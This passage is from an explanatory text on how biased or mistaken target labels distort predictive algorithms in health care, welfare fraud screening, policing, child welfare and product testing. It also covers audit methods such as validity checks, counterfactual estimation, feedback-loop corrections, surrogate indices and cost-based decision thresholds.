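The 84% comes from an experiment. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product, but their paper does not report a release. Although Optum worked with the researchers, it called the study's conclusions "misleading" in a statement quoted by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said that the cost model is only one of many pieces of information and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient matters most.

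In the study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, which is not significantly different. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who joined.

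Two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they told the company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it.

Other companies sold software that predicted costs in much the same way. *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, counted at least half a dozen such products in wide use. In one case Ross examined, the algorithm scored a White patient four times as high as a Black patient with very similar health problems. None of the leading developers warned customers about racial disparities. They had a commercial reason to keep predicting cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how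 well they predicted cost, so a vendor that switched to predicting illness would probably have ranked lower.

The consulting firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its models for Medicare patients using the same definition of bias and found none. This is a vendor's assessment of its own product, but unlike Optum's, the models are based on diagnoses, which may help explain the different result.

Similar mismatches occur elsewhere in health care. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide based on work with dozens of organisations, reports that aiming at the wrong target is a far more common cause of bias than predicting the right target badly for some groups. For example, clinics want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their software predicts any missed appointment, including those missed for lack of transport. Emergency departments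 want to find patients who need immediate attention, but the usual triage index depends partly on how many resources a nurse expects a patient to use. At one large medical centre, the index identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

Users may not know what their software predicts. The playbook describes an imagined audit in which the team using a tool says that it predicts "risk". The auditor learns only from the developer's promotional material that "risk" means next year's costs.

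### Was the cost label a mistake?

The research team has described the problem in two ways. A January 2019 abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, attributes the choice of label to differences between the objectives of society and those of private actors in health care. It argues that the algorithm was optimising the right variable from the private point of view, which would make the case a conflict of interest. The full paper, published in October, calls cost a reasonable choice of label and describes how the manufacturer helped change it, which sounds more like proxy error.

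There is some evidence of a conflict. The patients in the study were covered by contracts that, as Government Technology explains, pass financial risk for the cost and quality of care to doctors and hospitals. A hospital with such a contract gains when the cost of caring for an expensive patient falls. Ross also found that providers had bought these products under pressure to control costs and avoid readmission penalties.

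The manufacturer's cooperation is only weak evidence against a conflict. A company facing publicity about racial bias has a reason to cooperate whatever its customers want, and the new index still included cost.

Even a hospital that cared only about money would probably do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management mainly prevents the crises that send patients to hospital. It increases spending on primary care and help at home, and does not lower spending overall. The hospital could therefore save little on a patient whose treatment is expensive but unavoidable.

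In the experiment, predicting avoidable costs instead of total costs raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, and predicting chronic conditions raised it to 26.7%. By this measure, 6.9 of the 12.6 percentage points come from an error that an owner concerned only with money would want to correct. A conflict between money and health could account for the other 5.7. The split is rough, because the Black share is not the programme's aim and none of the labels measures what the programme would save or whom it would help. But it suggests that there was considerable proxy error, and that correcting it would have left some reasons to favour costly patients over sick ones.

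### Refused payments as a label for fraud

A medical bill is at least an accurate record of what someone paid. A fraud label often depends on an official's judgement.

People in the UK who claim Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't manage until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk before the department pays. Caseworkers review the high-risk requests and decide whether to approve them.

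DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target variable only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds most other details. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which summarises a National Audit Office report, adds that the training data included past fraud referrals and that the model can flag claims containing "fraud and error". A flagged claim may therefore contain an honest mistake rather than fraud.

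The DWP is more specific about how it checks the model. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the caseworker then refused to pay. Refusals are presumably more common when there is fraud, but someone who misunderstood a question or could not produce a document might also be refused.

The assessment compares how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often those referrals were "correct" in this sense. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

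| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35–44, but caseworkers refused a much smaller share of the older group's requests. Many older people therefore came under suspicion for requests that the department later approved. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so mistaken referrals were also more than twice as common among their requests.

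DWP concluded there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model in use. It said that a person always makes the decision, that approved requests flagged by the model typically took only one day longer, and that the model was about three times as effective at finding fraud as checking a random sample. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

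The department treats a higher referral rate for a group as a good sign if the group's referrals are also correct more often, as they were for people under 25. This is sound only if caseworkers judge every group by the same standard. If caseworkers were too quick to refuse young people, a model trained on their decisions would refer more young people, and caseworkers would refuse a larger share of those requests. The referral rate and the share of referrals counted as correct would both rise, and retraining on the same outcomes would not fix the problem. The department does not tell caseworkers which referrals come from the model, and it mixes in randomly chosen requests. These precautions discourage caseworkers from deferring to the model but do not correct any prejudice of their own.

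DWP can't check race at all because too few of the people referred answered its equality questions. Amnesty International, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". DWP is also testing another model to choose existing claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites Administrative Fairness Lab research that found that only 21% of such reviews identify a payment error.

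### Arrests as a label for crime

US judges often have to decide whether to detain an arrested person before trial, and they may consult a score that estimates the person's risk to public safety. Developers want to predict crime, but they train the scoring tools on later arrests and convictions because the police never learn about many crimes.

Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on where the police are. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone data to estimate actual driving speeds, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after accounting for differences in speeding.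 A tool trained to predict arrests can therefore overstate the danger posed by people from heavily policed areas.

People who defend predicting arrests often propose counting only arrests for violent crime, which many consider a more accurate measure of offending. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of violent incidents in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. They found racial disparities in the chance of arrest, but their size and even their direction depended on the characteristics of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence. Restricting the label to violent crime therefore does not make it neutral, though the label does not always exaggerate offending by Black people.

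### How extra information can make a model worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting the training procedure to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra inputs can make a model worse at predicting the true outcome when the label is a biased measure of it.

Two neighbourhoods have 400 residents each. In each, the same 160 residents commit offences every year. The police arrest 75% of offenders each year in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 25% in the other. They never arrest anyone innocent, and an arrest in one year does not change a person's chance of arrest in the next.

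| Neighbourhood and record after year one | People | Offend in year two | Arrested in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy policing, no arrest | 280 | 40 (14%) | 30 (11%) |
| Light policing, no arrest | 360 | 120 (33%) | 30 (8%) |
| Heavy policing, arrested | 120 | 120 (100%) | 90 (75%) |
| Light policing, arrested | 40 | 40 (100%) | 10 (25%) |

Among people who have not been arrested, those in the heavily policed neighbourhood are less likely to offend, because the police would probably have caught them already if they were offenders. But they are more likely to be arrested in year two, because the police catch a larger share of the remaining offenders.

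A model that uses only people's records predicts a 9% risk of arrest for people with no recorded arrest and a 62.5% risk for people with one. A model that also uses their neighbourhood predicts the percentages in the last column. Its average squared error is lower than the first model's for arrests (0.105 compared with 0.115) but higher for offending (0.209 compared with 0.198).

The general result uses Y for the true outcome, X for the original inputs and Z for the added one. Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X,Z) are the best predictions of the proxy without and with Z, and G is the amount by which Z reduces the squared error on the proxy. Then

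E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = G − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]

The left side is the increase in error on the true outcome. G is never negative, so an input that is more useful for predicting the proxy raises this error more, unless higher predictions also go with more of the true outcome among people with the same X. In the example, higher predictions go with less of the true outcome, so the covariance term adds 0.0018 to the G of 0.0095, for a total increase of about 0.011.

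As a rule of thumb, when an added input has a linear effect in the model, a designer should leave it out if its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, with the other inputs held constant. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps.

But the designer usually can't observe the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, using real data on rearrests but simulated data on offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and worsened predictions when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They could not tell from the data which assumption was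 right.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a firmer test with data from the care programme, which include a measure of health. Using a synthetic version of the data released by the original researchers, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the following year, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Milliman's diagnosis-based models may have benefited from something similar.

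The playbook advises organisations to focus on the target rather than the inputs, since a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. Removing inputs can still reduce the harm from a biased target, though the target remains biased. Adjusting the model separately for each group is riskier. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows that attempts to make predictions of a biased target equally reliable for every group can introduce unfairness in the outcome that matters.

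### The designer's options

The easiest remedy is often to predict a different label from the same records, as in the care programme, where the hospital already had data on chronic illness. But the new label can have gaps too. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so a count of diagnoses also misses some people who struggle to get care. The playbook therefore recommends comparing a model's scores with several measures of health, including blood tests.

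A designer can also combine several labels, as the researchers and the manufacturer did with health and cost. This helps most when the labels have different faults, since an average of measures that all understate a group's needs will also understate them. Someone also has to choose the weights. Giving cost half the weight in an index means deciding how much savings should matter relative to illness, and a data scientist may make that decision without consulting anyone.

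Collecting the intended outcome directly takes more work. Doctors usually grade arthritis of the knee from an X-ray, but the standard grades miss some causes of pain, particularly in underserved groups. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead trained a model to predict the pain patients reported, and its predictions explained much more of the racial gap in pain than the standard grades. Where collecting the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group. Even if that group is too small to train a model, researchers can use its data to learn which inputs to leave out. For instance, DWP could have specialists investigate a random sample of requests in depth and record fraud and honest mistakes separately.

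The last option is not to predict at all. The playbook advises organisations to suspend or abandon a biased model that they can't fix. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise a whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and use those predictions to make decisions about them. They examined eight such applications, including tools that predict reoffending, and found that the same objections applied to all eight and that redesigning the systems would not easily overcome them. These objections include the mismatch between the label and the real goal, the limited predictability of people's lives, and the fact that a good prediction does not necessarily show which action would help. They think developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone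 uses it.

Organisations that give up prediction still have to make decisions, and the alternatives have drawbacks too. Before DWP had its model, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before receiving an advance. This treated claimants alike but added a step for people who needed money quickly. Random checks would also treat claimants alike, but by the department's figures each check would find only about a third as much fraud. That figure relies on the same caseworker refusals as the rest of the department's assessment, so it is unclear how much of the difference is really fraud.

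## Testing whether the recorded outcome measures the intended one

Nobody has a complete record of fraud, so an auditor who suspects that refused payments are a poor label for it can't compare the two directly. But the auditor can test the label in other ways. The easiest tests need only the scores and some knowledge of the subject. Others need records of past decisions or results from experiments, so an auditor would usually leave them until later.

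### Checks from the social sciences

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts these fields' methods to computer systems. It distinguishes reliability, which means that similar inputs give similar results, from construct validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure, and divides construct validity into seven kinds. Several of its examples concern value-added models, which many US school districts use to score teachers by the change in their pupils' test results.

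| Property | What it requires | Evidence against a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Scores stay the same if the construct has not changed | A New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Scores look plausible | A measure of social status puts baristas above chief executives |
| Content validity | The measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else | Income leaves out wealth, so a rich artist who earns little gets too low a status |
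| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other measures that are already known to be valid | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Scores track other constructs only as far as the constructs are related | A measure of social status correlates perfectly with gender |
| Predictive validity | Scores predict related facts that did not go into them | Black and White patients with the same predicted costs differ in health |
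| Hypothesis validity | Scores reproduce well-supported findings | People of low status usually have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes are healthy |
| Consequential validity | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Teachers teach to the test because their jobs depend on the scores |

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with the accuracy test that data scientists normally run, which measures how well a model predicts the label in data not used to train it. The health-cost algorithm would have passed that test.

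Agreement between measures can also mislead when they share the same error. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools trained on arrests, but all of these tools would miss the same undetected crimes.

Some checks take little effort. Human Rights Watch reported that the UK's Universal Credit system added up all the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive less benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have anticipated this by moving the start of the window and seeing whether the measured income changed.

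Even comparing caseworkers' refusals with specialists' findings would not settle whether refusals measure fraud, since Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same approach to language models that researchers use to judge other systems' output.

### Comparing permitted and forbidden outcomes

Jacobs and Wallach give no threshold for how closely a score may track something it should not. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, uses a comparison instead. A model should predict permitted outcomes better than forbidden ones. For a law school, grades might be a permitted outcome and race a forbidden one. For a tool that diagnoses depression, a forbidden outcome might be chronic pain, which often occurs alongside depression but may need different treatment.

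With one permitted outcome y and one forbidden outcome ỹ, the test has three steps.

1. Using data set aside for the purpose, the auditor converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. This is called calibration. It gives each person i a probability pᵢ for the permitted outcome and p̃ᵢ for the forbidden one.
2. The auditor calculates the loss ℓ on each outcome and subtracts: Δᵢ = ℓ(ỹᵢ, p̃ᵢ) − ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ). A positive difference means that the model predicted the permitted outcome better for that person.
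3. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the average difference is zero or less. The model passes only if the data reject this hypothesis.

When there are several permitted outcomes, the auditor ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the forbidden outcome tends to have the largest loss. In both versions, a model passes only if there is strong enough evidence that it is valid, so one that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the permitted one has a small chance of passing, typically 5%. But a model that does not pass may still be valid, because the sample may have been too small to show it.

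Coston tried the test on US law school data. The model used entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Compared with these three, gender was the hardest to predict for 45.7% of people and the easiest for 2.4%, so the model passed the test for gender. Race was the easiest to predict for 91%, so the test did not show that the model predicts success better than it predicts race.

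The 91% figure makes the result for race look clearer than it is, because 93% of the people in the data are White. After calibration, a model with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being White. Log loss, the measure used here, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so this model's loss would be 0.07 for every White person. For an outcome that happens half the time, such as above-median grades, a model with no information has a loss of 0.69. Coston intends calibration to make the losses comparable, but it doesn't remove this advantage for lopsided outcomes. That advantage may also explain why a second model, trained to hide race, did not pass either, although the correlation between its scores and race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the first.

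The ranking scale, which does not depend on how common each outcome is, gives better evidence that the first model carries information about race. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict.

Coston also tested COMPAS, with arrest within two years as the permitted outcome. The forbidden outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The scores did not pass for age. They also narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 when passing required a value below 0.025. Coston had halved the usual threshold of 0.05 to account for running two tests, so the scores would have passed for race if that had been the only test.

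Passing the test would have shown only that the scores predicted arrests better than race, and arrests are a doubtful measure of crime. The data also excluded defendants who had been detained and so had no chance to reoffend, although the tool is meant to assess them too. Coston therefore describes the test as necessary but not sufficient.

### When past help hides the risk

The missing defendants are one example of decision dependence, the more general problem that the recorded outcomes a model learns from partly reflect what officials did at the time.

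US child-welfare agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). Staff decide which calls to investigate, and agencies in several states have been developing or adopting tools that help by predicting outcomes such as whether someone will report the same child again. The risk without an investigation is E[Y(0) | X], where Y is whether the child is reported again and X is what the agency knows about the child. A model trained on all past cases instead estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under the decisions staff made in those cases.

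In this invented example, staff investigate most calls about children with several earlier reports and few calls about other children. Investigated families get help, which lowers the risk of a new report.

| | Several earlier reports | No earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated | 900 | 100 |
| Reported again after an investigation | 180 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| Not investigated | 100 | 900 |
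| Reported again without an investigation | 50 (50%) | 270 (30%) |
| Reported again, all calls | 230 (23%) | 290 (29%) |

A model trained on all the calls estimates a risk of 23% for the first group and 29% for the second. The first group's estimate is lower because the agency has been helping that group. Without an investigation, the first group's risk is 50% and the second's is 30%, so staff who followed the model would start investigating the lower-risk group first.

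Zhang and Coston give two formulas that recover the intended risk. Let T be 1 if staff investigated and 0 if they did not. The first formula, outcome regression, uses only the cases without an investigation:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

In the example, this gives 50/100 = 50% and 270/900 = 30%. The second formula, inverse propensity weighting, also relies on the outcomes of those cases, but gives more weight to the kinds of children who rarely went without an investigation:

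E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY | X], where w = 1/P(T = 0 | X) if T = 0, and w = 0 otherwise

Only a tenth of the first group went without an investigation, so each of those children counts ten times, and the estimate is (50 × 10)/1,000 = 50%. In the second group, each such child counts 1/0.9 times, so the estimate is (270/0.9)/1,000 = 30%.

Both formulas depend on the same assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of a child whom staff did not investigate is the one that child would have had under a new decision not to investigate.
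- No interference: investigating one child does not change the outcome for another. Siblings could violate this.
- Ignorability: among children with the same X, the decision to investigate had nothing to do with their risk.
- Overlap: for every X, staff left at least some children uninvestigated.

Ignorability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Liu and colleagues note that it can fail when an official reacts to something the data do not include, such as a person's demeanour. If call workers investigate whenever the caller sounds frightened, the children they don't investigate are safer than their records suggest, so both formulas underestimate the risk for those they do investigate. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether this has happened.

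The real gap may be smaller than in the example. In data from Allegheny County, staff investigated about half the calls, and 25% of all the children were reported again. Zhang and Coston estimate the average risk at 30% without an investigation and 20% with one. The 25% average would therefore understate the risk without an investigation by only five percentage points, but this does not show how large the error is for particular groups of children.

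Old records can also overstate risk. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for scores that don't reflect recent reforms, such as services that make released defendants less likely to be arrested again.

Analysts who leave the coding to an AI model may not get either formula, as Zhang and Coston found in an experiment with 11 models. They sent each model seven wordings of the request, 30 times each, and counted a response as a success if its code used an accepted method of estimating the outcome without intervention. The table shows the success rates for three of the wordings.

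| Models | Information in the request | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six older | No hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six older | How decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Six older | Target, assumption and procedure | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer | No hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer | How decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Five newer | Target, assumption and procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

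The high rate for employment may be misleading. The data came from a job-training study well known in causal inference research, and Zhang and Coston suspect the models had seen similar analyses during training. The newer models' near-perfect results when given a plain description of the setting are more encouraging, because an agency can write such a description without a statistician.

Correct code can still rest on a false assumption. When prompted to train only on cases without the intervention, nearly all the models did so, but few included a warning about the assumptions the method requires. At least one of these assumptions appeared in 2.4% of the older models' successful responses and 21.1% of the newer models'. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, so the success rates reflect the choice of method, not the quality of the predictions.

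A poor label can also become worse when past decisions affect the recorded outcome. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the health-cost data and compared patients inside and outside the care programme. Among patients without high medical need, the cost label wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those in the programme and 37% of those outside it. Among patients with high need, the label missed 13% of those in the programme and 39% of those outside it. Closer supervision probably led to more treatment, and so higher bills, for patients in the programme. An auditor should therefore measure a label's errors separately for people who received help and people who did not. In experiments on partly simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues found that correcting only for the flawed label, or only for the effects of past decisions,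 left considerable errors.

### Patrols that confirm their own records

The child-welfare agency at least learns what happens to the children it does not investigate, whereas a police force learns little about unreported crimes in places it does not patrol. If the force uses its records to predict where to patrol, its later records will depend on those predictions.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 arrests in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, one patrol goes to a district chosen at random in proportion to the recorded arrests, and it makes an arrest on one day in ten. Over 1,000 days, it will make about 60 arrests in 600 days in A and 40 in 400 days in B, bringing the recorded totals to about 120 and 80. The gap has doubled, and A still gets about 60% of the patrols even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

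Kristian Lum and William Isaac brought this problem to wide attention in 2016 with a study of drug crime data from Oakland, California. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum explains that they wanted to show how prediction software may amplify the biases in police records. They estimated that people in all parts of the city used drugs at about the same rate. Yet some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas around them, according to an American Mathematical Society column on the study. Lum and Isaac ran the records through a published algorithm from the company PredPol and found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

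Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics. In their model, each recorded incident is a coloured ball in an urn. A ball drawn at random determines where the patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If n is the number of balls for a district and λ is the chance that a patrol there finds a crime, the probability that the next recorded incident comes from district A is

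n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Past records therefore affect where patrols go as much as the actual crime rate does. If areas A and B have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends only on the starting records and luck. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

This process can take a very long time when the rates are close. At 10% and 11%, the ratio of A's records to B's falls tenfold only when B's records have grown about a hundred billion times. The process is much faster when the rates differ more and the software discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts over 1,000 days, removing each ball with 1% probability after every round. The simulation ended up sending all patrols to a district that should have received 56.7% of them.

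PredPol objected to the choice of drug crimes, telling Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not predict them because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others asked whether the findings applied, given that PredPol learned from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

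The urn model's results depend heavily on where the reports come from. If residents' reports and patrols' discoveries have equal weight, and residents report crime at its true rate, the formula derived by Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols. That is close to the correct 56.7%, so the objection has some force for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft. But residents of some areas may report less crime than others, and their reports would then add their own bias. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own algorithm with both kinds of report, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

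There is less evidence from actual use. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that Lum and Isaac's study did not involve any predictions that the police had used. In 2018 PredPol's founders published research using data from Los Angeles and reported that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software did not make matters worse, but it is not evidence that the arrests reflected crime, because the analysts could have had the same bias.

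Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that does not require changing the software. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to B, the police would discard 90% of the incidents that patrols discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, the patrols would discover nine times as many incidents in A, but the two districts would contribute equally to the training data. The correction works only if the police record who discovered each incident and patrols find crime at its true rate. It does not help if officers stop people more readily in one district than in the other.

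### Short-term measures of long-term outcomes

Sometimes the true outcome can be observed, but too late to guide the decision. A city that wants people to stay in work cannot wait five years to choose a job programme, so it may judge programmes by how many participants have a job after three months. A short-term measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate.

Technology companies face the same problem when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry interviews, describes the simplest solution. A company uses the short-term effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-term effect. A more elaborate method combines several early measures into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome learned from older data. For early measures S, long-term outcome Y and pre-treatment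 characteristics X, the index is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between people who received the new treatment and those who did not.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the conditions for this to work. The treatment must be as good as random among people with the same X, as it is in an experiment. Once S and X are known, the treatment must add no information about the long-term outcome. The relationship between the early measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in the older data as in the new experiment.

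An invented job programme shows how the second condition can fail. In past data, 80% of people with a job after three months also had one after two years, compared with 30% of those without a job after three months. The programme raises the share with a job after three months from 40% to 60%, so the index predicts that employment after two years will rise from 50% to 60%. But suppose the programme finds people temporary jobs, and only 55% of participants with a job after three months also have one after two years. Employment after two years then falls from 50% to 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 30% = 45%. The programme improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

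Hidden causes can produce the same error. Motivated people may both find work sooner and keep it longer, so past data can exaggerate how much an early job helps. Adding more early measures, such as wages and contract type, makes it more plausible that they capture all the programme's effects. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index built from them can still fail if something unrecorded, like motivation, affects both the early measures and the later outcome.

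An organisation can test candidate surrogates more directly on old trials whose long-term results are now known. It can work out which decision each surrogate would have led to at the time and count how often that decision was right. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) does this with trials at Netflix and concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and shorter trials outweighs the loss of reliability.

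*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses a surrogate index to decide which customers should receive a treatment, with revenue over 18 months as the true outcome. After 18 months, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from the actual effects, except in the first month. A policy based directly on revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered, even though all the candidates measured the same kind of thing.

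An auditor who uses old trials in this way should estimate the short-term and long-term effects from different participants. If the same participants are used for both, a treatment group that happens to include unusually loyal customers will show gains on both measures, and the surrogate will look better than it is. Old trials are also a poor guide to new kinds of treatment. If none of the city's earlier programmes offered temporary jobs, the city could not have foreseen the surrogate paradox from its records.

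The right check for bias between groups depends on whether a label comes before the true outcome, as a surrogate does, or after it, as medical bills do. Mhasawade and colleagues consider an auditor who uses an unbiased measure to compare people from different groups who have the same score. If a later measure, such as a diagnosis, differs between the groups, the true outcome must differ too. If the later measure doesn't differ, the true outcome still might, because the measure may be too crude to show it. If a surrogate doesn't differ, neither does the true outcome, but a difference in the surrogate may not lead to a difference in the true outcome.

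### Accurate measures of the wrong aim

The landlords' association in the earlier example could pass nearly all these tests with a tool that would still overlook the tenant who would end up in a shelter. An auditor could check the association's ledgers against bank records, confirm that the model predicts lost rent better than race, correct for past aid and find no feedback.

Only a test of consequential validity would include her in the audit. Under this test, Jacobs and Wallach ask what world we wish to live in, and they want people to debate such questions openly as questions of value rather than hide them in the mathematics. An auditor can count how many tenants the tool sends to shelters and how much rent it saves, but these figures don't determine how many shelter stays the savings are worth.

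## Setting the cost of each kind of error

Deciding how many shelter stays a given amount of rent is worth means deciding how much each kind of mistake should count. A tool that selects people for help can pick someone who doesn't need it (a false positive) or miss someone who does (a false negative). Its loss function and decision rule together determine how heavily each error is weighted. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that the simplest scoring, 0–1 loss, assigns one point to every error and so treats both kinds as equally bad. A team that keeps this default is still choosing how to weight the errors.

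### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a patient has pneumonia, and a doctor has to decide whether to treat. A false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN, and a correct decision costs nothing.

1. Treatment is a mistake if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP.
2. Sending the patient home is a mistake if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × c_FN.
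3. Treatment is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN, or p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If both errors cost the same, the doctor should treat patients whose probability of pneumonia is above 50%. If a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Among patients at that threshold, the doctor treats 99 healthy people for every person with pneumonia, so the false alarms cost as much in total as the one missed case would have.

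The rule works only when the scores are true probabilities. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores that only rank patients are not enough, because a 1% threshold has no meaning unless about one in a hundred patients with a score of 1% is ill.

The threshold also depends on whose costs go into it. In this invented example, a false alarm costs an insurer $500 for a scan and drugs, and a missed case costs it $4,500 for a later hospital stay. The patient would pay $100 to avoid the side effects of unnecessary treatment and $9,900 to avoid the danger of a missed case.

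| Whose costs | False alarm | Missed case | Treat above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $500 | $4,500 | 10% |
| Patient | $100 | $9,900 | 1% |
| Both added together | $600 | $14,400 | 4% |

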